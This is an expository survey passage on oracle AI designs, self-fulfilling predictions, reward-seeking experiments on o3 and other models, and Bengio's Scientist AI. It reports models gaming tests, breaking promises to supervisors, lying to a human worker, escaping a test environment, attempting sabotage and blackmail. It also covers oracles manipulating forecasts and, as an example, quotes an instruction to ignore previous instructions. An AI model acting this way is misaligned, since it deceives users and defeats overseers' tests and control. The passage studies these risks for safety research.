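Armstrong and O'Rourke take S to be a proper scoring rule, which for a numerical quantity means that the best answer is its expected value. They build such a rule from any strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

Let m be the expected value of F. The expected score is then g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), and its derivative with respect to o is (m − o)g″(o). Since g″ is positive, the expected score rises while o is below m and falls when o is above it, so the best answer is o = m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term F² that doesn't affect which answer is best.

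The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score when one occurs. That probability is constant, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that nobody reads cannot change F. Announcing 0.99 for the bank would earn nothing if depositors saw it, and would score badly if they didn't, because the bank would then fail with its ordinary probability.

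To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company number i earns 26 − i. If the forecast is public, investors and consumers respond to it, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the forecast. Take company 20, which earns 6 without an announcement. A well-trained counterfactual oracle answers 6. Once people read this, the company earns

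0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A public forecast x comes true only if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not on public forecasts, because when a forecast that would have been exactly right if unannounced is made public, every profitable company earns 30% more than forecast.

The design can also work with an ordinary sequence predictor instead of a reward-seeking oracle, as Armstrong (2019) shows in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, constructs a counterfactual oracle from a deliberately altered model of the world. In machine-learning terms, the idea amounts to training on a random sample of questions and keeping the answers to those questions hidden. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight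 vs. training data* describes a closely related method, in which the decision to use a case for training comes after the system has responded. If the system can't predict which cases will be used for training, it can't behave well only on those cases.

The obvious drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. Sometimes the user wants this. A health minister who asks how many infections to expect if policy stays the same can use the answer as a warning, and be glad if it turns out wrong. But an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast comes out gets 6 when the right figure is 10.5. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who has read the answer knows its premise is false.

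The questions must also have answers that a machine can check without human judgement. This works for share prices and rainfall, but is much harder for a question like "will this treatment work?", because someone must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, without having seen the oracle's answer. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, the other ninety-nine give it no feedback.

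Several oracles can undermine one another. If one oracle's answer is erased and the user asks a second oracle the same question, the first can anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. A commenter under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that it would not be enough for one user to follow this rule, since rival firms might each run an oracle with its own random erasures. When one firm hid its forecast, the others' forecasts would still move the market. The firms would have to hide their answers on the same occasions, which seems hard to arrange among competing investors.

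### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but allows only a few possible answers. The users draw up a list of answers that they believe contains nothing dangerous, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". For longer messages, they estimate the length of the shortest text that could manipulate a reader into doing something harmful and permit only shorter texts.

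For example, L might name the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which share will do best next week. If r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week, its reward could be

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best performer then earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle has to maximize its reward for each answer separately. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together formed a dangerous message. Using several oracles can recreate the problem. Suppose users trust messages of up to five bits (32 possible answers), but their question needs ten bits (1,024 possible answers). They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.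 If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can gain by contributing half of a dangerous message.

A drug design or a legal argument won't fit into five bits, so a low-bandwidth oracle mainly helps people choose among options they already have. But its answers don't need to be checked automatically. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking the oracle which of many research projects is most likely to succeed, funding its choice and another project picked at random, and rewarding it according to how much better its choice turned out, a comparison that can be entirely subjective.

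An oracle limited to short answers can still make self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose it may only say whether the bank will fail, and earns a point for being right. Answering "no" leaves the probability of failure at 0.10 and is right 90% of the time, while answering "yes" starts a run and is right 99% of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this design are ones where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. The bank question fails this test, but recognizing that requires a rough idea of how depositors would react.

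### Forecasting the result of each action

Later researchers have looked for ways to let people read detailed forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for influencing them. One option is to ask what would happen under each possible response. In a simple version of Boeken and colleagues' Covid example, a government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above one half leads to few infections and a lower one leads to many. But the pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" stays true whatever the government does. This requires that the forecast affect infections only through the decision about distancing.

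The forecaster can still influence which action people choose. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm that we can put in medical terms. Treatment A cures a patient with probability 0.5 and treatment B with probability 0.25. The doctor picks whichever the oracle rates higher, and the oracle's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it reports both figures honestly, the doctor picks A and the expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, the doctor picks B and the expected score is

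0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

This is better for the oracle because treatment B's failure is easier to predict than the outcome of treatment A, which is a coin toss. Nobody takes treatment A, so nobody discovers that the figure is false.

Hudson's remedy is to consult two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. Suppose both report that treatment A works 20% of the time. The doctor picks B, and both rewards are zero. One predictor can do better by reporting the true 50%. If the doctor goes by the more favourable report for each treatment, he or she will choose A. The accurate predictor then has an expected score of −0.69 and the other −0.92, so the accurate one's expected reward is about 0.22. Neither predictor gains by steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment, because that raises both scores equally.

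In Hudson's toy experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than just taking away the incentive. But the main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Two copies of the same model might also both predict 20% and stay there, neither gaining nor losing from it.

Boeken and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to score only the gap between the forecast and the probability that results from it. In the squared-error formula, this means keeping (p − q)² and dropping q(1 − q). Announcements of 0.10 and 0.99 for the bank then score equally well. But q is unknown. For squared error, estimating the gap without bias requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and a bank goes through any given month only once.

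Oesterheld and colleagues change the training instead. At each step, they hold the current outcome probabilities fixed, adjust the forecast to match them, and only then let the world react to the new forecast. For company 20, the forecasts would run 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5. The system never compares one self-fulfilling outcome with another, so it never learns to prefer a crash, though its forecasts can still lead to one. In their bank example, this procedure settles at 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any above it, so an arbitrary starting point can determine whether the bank is likely to fail.

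### Answering with a set

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, something has to determine which one the oracle gives. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but tries to remove the oracle's choice among answers. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the reply. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that the actual probability, although 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle gives no answer, the probability is 0.4.

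Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. A reader might take any part of the reported set C seriously and act on it. If f(C′) is the probability of success after people adopt the part C′, the oracle should report the smallest set for which

{f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C} = C.

The set contains exactly the probabilities that could result from some reading of it. The empty part counts as giving no answer, so the set always includes the baseline of 0.4. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest such set exists. If the answer has no effect on the world, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

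The rule is simpler if the oracle may only report intervals. Suppose higher forecasts never lower the chance of success, and the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to the individual numbers in it. The answer then runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking, reacting and asking again. For the startup, announcing 0.4 leads to about 0.31, announcing that leads to about 0.23, and the sequence continues down to 0.1, so the oracle reports "between 0.1 and 0.4".

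This omits what may be the most useful fact for the founder, that the company would probably succeed if everyone expected it to. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but its answer, "between 0.1 and 0.9", is too wide to help much with a decision. Answers that aren't restricted to intervals can also be awkward. In one numerical version, where ambiguity itself unsettles the founder, the smallest set is a band from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus some scattered points above it.

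Because programmers fix the rule in advance, the system has no discretion it could learn to exploit. Heitzig suggests using the rule to break ties in Scientist AI, which has its own method for handling predictions that change outcomes. But the programmers still have to choose between the narrow and the even-handed version, and the calculation needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer. People react only to the answer the oracle announces, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate their reactions to the others.

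## Whether answering hard questions requires pursuing goals

Even an oracle whose score doesn't depend on how its answers affect readers might end up with goals, if answering hard questions requires them. Yudkowsky and others argue that answering a hard question takes a search over possible answers, and that a good search sets its own subgoals and decides how much effort to spend on each. They conclude that training a model to succeed at such questions tends to produce a model that pursues goals.

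### Search and subgoals

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* illustrates the first step with the Rubik's Cube. A computer can easily check whether a sequence of turns solves a scrambled cube, and count the turns. But there is no perfect way to measure the distance between two positions, so the computer can't just keep choosing the turn that brings it closer. It also can't try every sequence, the way Karnofsky's program loops over all possible actions. With 18 possible turns at each step, there are 18²⁰ (about 10²⁵) sequences of 20 turns, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 400 million years. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 turns, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer.

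People managed this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new software to exploit it. Yudkowsky concluded that to improve on human solutions, an oracle would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its answers would then depend partly on what its programmers told it to look for and partly on which answers its methods happened to find easily.

Not every difficult question requires search, since a trained network can propose a good chess move without any visible search. But it is hard to dispute that search is needed for questions unlike any the system was trained on, such as an open problem in mathematics.

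The second step also describes real behavior. A program searching for a proof might work on a lemma it predicts will help, drop it after an hour, and try a special case instead. It chooses each step based on the predicted result, as an agent does. But its subgoals are about formulas, and it matters a great deal whether they are also about anything else.

We can compare two programs that both try to prove a statement s. The first looks for a text p such that

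C(s, p) = 1,

where C is a proof checker that outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The second looks for the action a that maximises

P(a valid proof of s gets found | do(a)).

A program can search extremely hard for a proof without developing the instrumental goals that worry people, such as keeping itself switched on. The program scores each text only as a proof, and unplugging it would end the search without changing how good any proof is. Instrumental goals come from comparing actions by their effect on the program's own success, because an action that keeps the power on then scores higher.

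The distinction is clear when programmers write the search themselves, but less clear when the system decides how to search, as Yudkowsky's oracle would. A system that writes and runs its own code uses memory and time, and can interfere with other programs on the same machine. To choose its steps well, it has to estimate their effects on the computer, which is a small part of the world. Engineers can limit how much of the world the code affects by running it on an isolated machine, though the system then has something to gain from getting around the limits.

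### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to begin succeeding at long tasks without also beginning to want things more. He uses "want" to describe behaviour, not a feeling, so a system wants a result if it keeps steering towards it when something gets in the way.

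A large project illustrates the reasoning. While a system spends several weeks building software, a supplier changes its product, a test turns out to be faulty and an early design decision proves wrong. A system that stops at the first surprise never finishes. To finish, a system must be good at noticing obstacles, which sometimes include people, and finding ways around them, even when nobody listed them beforehand.

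*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, likewise argues that longer tasks demand more initiative, and that AIs become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests; GPT-4, which told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA; and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes altered the tests its code was supposed to pass. These models found methods that nobody had suggested to them, but each was working on a task that somebody had set. The cases are therefore better evidence of how freely models choose methods than of whether they have goals of their own.

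One of Soares's critics accepted that AIs would do long tasks but denied that this would require goals that stay the same across situations. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers preferred to typical bookshop novels at least half the time and, if so, an 85% chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. On this view, much of the apparent drive comes from the scaffold, which prompts the model to plan, carry out the plan, criticise the result and start again. Another participant objected that the whole disagreement was about the term "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure.

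Models have since worked on one task for far longer than GPT-4 could. Fable 5.2, for example, spent 30 hours on Fermat's Last Theorem. In Soares's behavioural sense, it wanted to prove the theorem, at least while it was working on it. His critic could accept this too, because a model that pursues a proof for 30 hours on request and then does something unrelated for the next customer has no lasting goal that we know of.

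### Goals that nobody designed

The third step concerns training, which can't favour one internal process over another if both lead to the same outputs. One of them might be an inner optimiser, a goal-seeking process that arises inside a trained model although nobody designed it. It could use parameters efficiently. A model has no room to store a separate response to every situation it will meet, but a general procedure for working out what leads to success would cover all of them.

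Evolution is the usual comparison. It selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants, and produced people who want food, friendship and status. Those goals served reproduction well enough in the environment where they evolved, but no longer reliably do so in a different one, where people use contraception.

A small-scale version of this comes from a video game. Reinforcement learning rewarded a program for collecting a coin, but the program learned to run to the right through the level instead, which works as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this as a famous example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To look for regularities in such failures, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation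 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they describe unintended goal-directed behaviour outside the training conditions as common.

Running to the right takes no planning, however, so the example shows that training can give a system the wrong target, but not that training created an optimiser. Until something blocked the path, a system with a fixed habit of running right would look the same as one searching for ways to get further right.

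Whether training produces goal-seeking presumably depends on how often the model already reasons that way and how much the score favours it. Text prediction doesn't favour it, because the score never depends on what the output causes. Goal-seeking could still arise as a by-product, and training would do nothing to remove it if the model predicted text equally well with it. Reinforcement learning can favour goal-seeking because it rewards results, and planning is often a good way to get them.

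### How much prediction can do alone

Language models acquired broad knowledge of medicine, law and programming by learning to predict fixed text, before anyone rewarded them for results. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes this as a sign that agents and tools will specialise. He accepts that people will build agents, but expects most of the intelligence to come from very large static models. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5 went into training the predictor, with only a light addition needed to turn it into a useful chatbot.

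That share has been shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used small chess models to study how best to divide computing power among stages of training. They trained each model first to predict moves in human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total computing budget grew.

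The results partly support Barak, since models with more prediction training also gained more from reinforcement learning afterwards. In the larger models, reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt but barely changed the chance of at least one success in sixteen. A model that solves a puzzle once in ten attempts already has a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

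of at least one success in sixteen, so much of the improvement may consist of doing reliably what the predictor could do occasionally. On hard puzzles, though, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, along with some incorrect ones.

Even if Barak is right about where intelligence comes from, the finished system may not be safe, because a small amount of further training can determine which of its many abilities a predictor uses, and for whom.

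### Imitating people who have goals

Predicting human behaviour requires some understanding of human goals. If White has spent five moves of a chess game preparing an attack on Black's king, a program must detect the attack to predict White's next move well. The program only estimates what the player will do. But if an engineer lets it play the move it predicts is most likely each turn, it will continue the attack, and its opponent would have no reason not to call it an agent.

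A model that predicts text can also take on the goals of the writer it imitates. If it continues a swindler's emails, it will ask for bank details, and if it continues a research diary, it will propose the next experiment. These goals depend on the prompt and disappear when it changes, so they are less worrying than a goal the model has in every conversation. They can still do damage while they last, and the people whose writing the model has learned from include liars and people who would do a lot to stay alive. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is meant to predict without imitating.

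Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, which also trains the model to predict text, in this case examples of good replies, often written by an earlier "teacher" model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had this training but no reinforcement learning. The model showed traits that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. Engels and Nanda traced both traits largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the replies with a different teacher's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

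A model can learn goal-like behaviour by imitation alone, even from examples that look fine to the developers. Engels and Nanda remark that once a teacher model has acquired a behaviour through reinforcement learning, it becomes easier to pass on to later models. An oracle trained only to predict text written by its company's agents may therefore pick up some of their habits.

### A test for reward-seeking

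Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated whether reinforcement learning gives a model the unintended goal of satisfying the grader, which they call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

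The researchers tested whether a model was following the grader by changing what it believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as blog posts, memos and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy used the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which changes what an action leads to and observes whether the behaviour changes.

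The documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because in early trials that mentioned only one party's preference, the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the six possible pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Each combination of style and pairing needed two copies, so they retrained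 every version 36 times.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. Behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

The team also tested a choice with higher stakes. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then gets a job it can complete by breaking that promise. Some versions of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the others learned the reverse.

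| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the experiment didn't teach it to lie. It showed that the model would largely stop lying if it believed the grader valued honesty, even when it also believed the company's leadership did not.

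The increase was clear in short Python problems and in the promise task, but smaller and sometimes uncertain in two other sets of tasks. Models that had learned to cheat on tests responded more to the grader than unmodified ones, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many respects to identify which difference matters, but the failed replication is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces reward-seeking.

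A model that tries to score well with its grader can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognise a safety test, in which they should refuse dangerous instructions, but then conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. By the end of the o3 run, the model's reasoning about tests and training was sometimes so elaborate that researchers had trouble telling whether it believed it was being tested.

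### Why such a habit would spread

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without anyone rewarding the trait itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the answer, the change in its frequency T is

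ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. Suppose 20% of a model's answers show the trait, and one training step makes these answers 1.2 times as probable and the others 0.95 times as probable. The covariance is then

0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04,

so the trait rises to 24%. It makes no difference whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely tended to accompany it.

To test this, researchers trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of hints that were right varied between training runs, from 10% to 90%. The researchers then tested the models on 512 new questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong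 hint. These models only answered questions, yet their training made them worse advisers for anyone who mentions a mistaken guess.

The same reasoning suggests that reward-seeking should become more common as training becomes more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward.

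A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each training step in which a strategy helps multiplies its odds by 1.01, and there are 1,000 steps. In a single environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and the odds of the general habit of thinking about the grader both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the 1,000 steps are instead split evenly among 100 environments, each with its own trick, a given trick helps in only 10 steps and its odds grow by a factor of about 1.1, while the general habit's odds still grow by a factor of about 21,000.

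*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, where sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Both arguments are strongest if thinking about the grader helps about equally across tasks. OpenAI's examples of models that misjudge the grader suggest that it sometimes doesn't. Developers can't avoid the problem just by training on fewer kinds of task, because that would make narrow tricks more rewarding.

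A trait that a model never shows can't spread in this way, so the earlier prediction training has a lasting influence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts its safety-relevant behaviour afterwards, although the frequencies can change dramatically. Combining how common a behaviour was at the start with how much the reward favoured it improved the predictions. A related equation, in which progress is proportional to the spread of rewards among a model's attempts, forecast the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

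### The same model in conversation and at work

If training instils habits that suit particular tasks, a model could behave well when answering questions and badly when acting as an agent. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) observed this. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic actually used. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

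Other teams have had trouble getting such severe results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions a reproduction by Sid Black and others on open models from 7 to 120 billion parameters, in which the models cheated consistently but misbehaved in other ways only inconsistently. The cheating is easier to reproduce. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to get a good score, but calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent", which fits a collection of habits better than a single plan.

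A model's good behaviour in chat is weak evidence that it will behave well as an agent inside a scaffold. It is also risky to infer from an agent's bad behaviour that the same model will behave badly when it only answers questions, because some of that behaviour may come from the tasks and the scaffold.

### An oracle trained by rewards

None of these experiments shows a pure text predictor acquiring goals beyond those of the writers it imitates. The growing preference for the grader appeared during reinforcement learning, and only in some models. This supports the claim that rewarding a model for results can give it an unintended aim, which is narrower than Yudkowsky's claim. It leaves open whether intelligence alone would do so.

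A company could use reinforcement learning without a scaffold, rewarding a model only for its answers to questions and never letting it run a command. The model would still be an oracle, because it would only output answers. But it might not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it could have an aim of its own. One of the clearest increases in reward-seeking in the o3 study was on short Python problems of this kind, each with one question and one answer.

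How much that matters depends on what the reward measures. If a program checks the model's proofs and never accepts an invalid one, a model that pursues only a high score will produce valid proofs. If people rate the answers, the same goal favours answers that look right to them, and flattering or deceptive answers may score higher than accurate ones, as they did in Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users.

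It also matters whether the model values the reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their test can't distinguish such a model from one that values the reward itself, because both do what they believe the grader rewards as long as a grader is present.

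## Scientist AI, a design for prediction without goals

Chatbots learn first by imitating people and then by earning rewards for results, and either kind of training can give a model aims that its developers did not choose. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would avoid both kinds. It would learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and its training would not depend on the effects of its answers. Bengio started the work in spring 2024, and it grew into LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026).

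### Learning theories before answering questions

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The team compares the two parts to the rules and play of Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but choosing a good move takes a large neural network. They likewise expect that learning how the real world works takes far less data than learning to answer every question about it. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate practice examples for the inference machine.

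The world model doesn't settle on a single theory. It weights each theory T by Bayes' rule,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T),

where D is the data, P(D | T) is how strongly the theory predicted the data, and P(T) is a prior probability that shrinks exponentially as the theory gets longer to write down. Statisticians call the resulting probabilities the Bayesian posterior.

Suppose two theories fit the trial data for a new drug equally well, but the second takes two more bits to write down. If every extra bit halves the prior, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first theory predicts no liver damage and the second predicts a 90% chance of it, so the system reports a risk of

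0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Ordinary training could produce a model that relies only on the first theory and predicts no risk. The main safety reason for the Bayesian approach is to avoid this overconfidence.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior. The 2025 paper suggests using GFlowNets, which train a network to sample theories in proportion to their weight instead of searching for the best one. By then, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in specialised fields.

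Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the most developed version of the design in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They specify a Predictor that estimates the posterior probability of any statement it is given, and argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

### One sentence through the pipeline

One of their examples comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². (This is supposed to explain why things fall without gravity.)

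A language model trained on this page learns to continue it in the same voice. Scientist AI's first stage, called contextualisation, instead turns the sentence into a record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. This stage treats only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proved statements as plain facts, and turns everything else into a record of who said what. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello, and a message telling the system to ignore all previous instructions becomes a record that someone wrote those words. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives this as a reason to expect familiar tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules to be much less effective.

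The second stage trains the Predictor on these records. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. A user can therefore ask both whether the Earth is accelerating upward and who says it is. The society's statement is very weak evidence. Suppose it would publish the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. The record then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so a one-in-a-million claim stays at about one in a million. Measurements are much stronger evidence. A flat Earth accelerating as one rigid body would produce the same apparent gravity everywhere, but measured gravity is about half a percent weaker at the equator than at the poles.

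For most claims, no record plainly states whether the claim is true, so the Predictor has to infer it. A second network, the Explainer, helps by proposing hidden causes, unobserved statements that would account for a record. Whenever a record reports a claim, the Explainer must propose, as one possible cause, that the claim is true. Here it might also propose that the society's members distrust official measurements. The Predictor estimates how likely each proposed cause is.

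Hidden causes also help with other questions, such as whether the society will repeat the claim next year. Let z be the statement that its members distrust official measurements. If the Predictor gives z a probability of 0.95, and gives a repeat a probability of 0.9 if z is true and 0.3 if it is false, the answer is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87.

The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, and training penalises inconsistencies between its probabilities. Whether or not it uses the Explainer, it can forecast what people with a mistaken belief will do without treating the belief as true.

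In the last stage, a scaffold decides whether to release the answer. The designers first choose a harmful event H. The scaffold then asks the Predictor how likely H would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it, and calculates

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold),

where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the difference reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. Telling someone that the Earth is almost certainly not accelerating upward adds no risk, so that answer goes out.

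LawZero also describes an answer that the scaffold would withhold. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85. The user receives only the output "noprediction".

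This check depends on a good definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem already. But they use the definition only in the guardrail, the part of the scaffold that blocks answers, and not as a training goal. A gap in the definition could let a harmful answer through, but training would not reward the Predictor for finding the gap.

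### What training may not reward

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on what the model's deployed outputs cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the score that training minimises, the procedure for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether developers have observed those effects, predict them or want them.

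The rule forbids much of what turns a language model into a product today. Developers could not reward answers that users like, or actions that complete a task. They also could not release several versions and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts, because a version could score highest by making its forecasts come true. Even a reward for saving lives would break the rule, since it would favour answers that saved lives over accurate ones.

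The Predictor may still predict consequences. It has to learn what would happen if the scaffold released a particular answer, but training scores that forecast only against the posterior, which depends on a fixed dataset. If developers later observe what an answer did, they may add the observation to the dataset for a future training run. Even if every training run obeyed the rule, a company could still select for consequences over a longer period by dropping whole designs because customers disliked their answers.

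Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Training therefore cannot favour one future over an equally likely alternative.

They illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to +10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. But the setup is symmetric between left and right, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 75% at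 +5 must announce 25% at −5. That makes the number likely to move away from +10, so the Predictor can't steer towards +10 from every position.

It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, and real situations such as elections or wars are much less symmetrical than a number line. Bengio and colleagues have not analysed how much protection remains in such cases, or established exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain rule.

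### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, but a trained network only approximates the posterior, and its errors might happen to be dangerous. The safety bound limits the probability that a Predictor is dangerous, meaning that deploying it with the guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with never answering anything.

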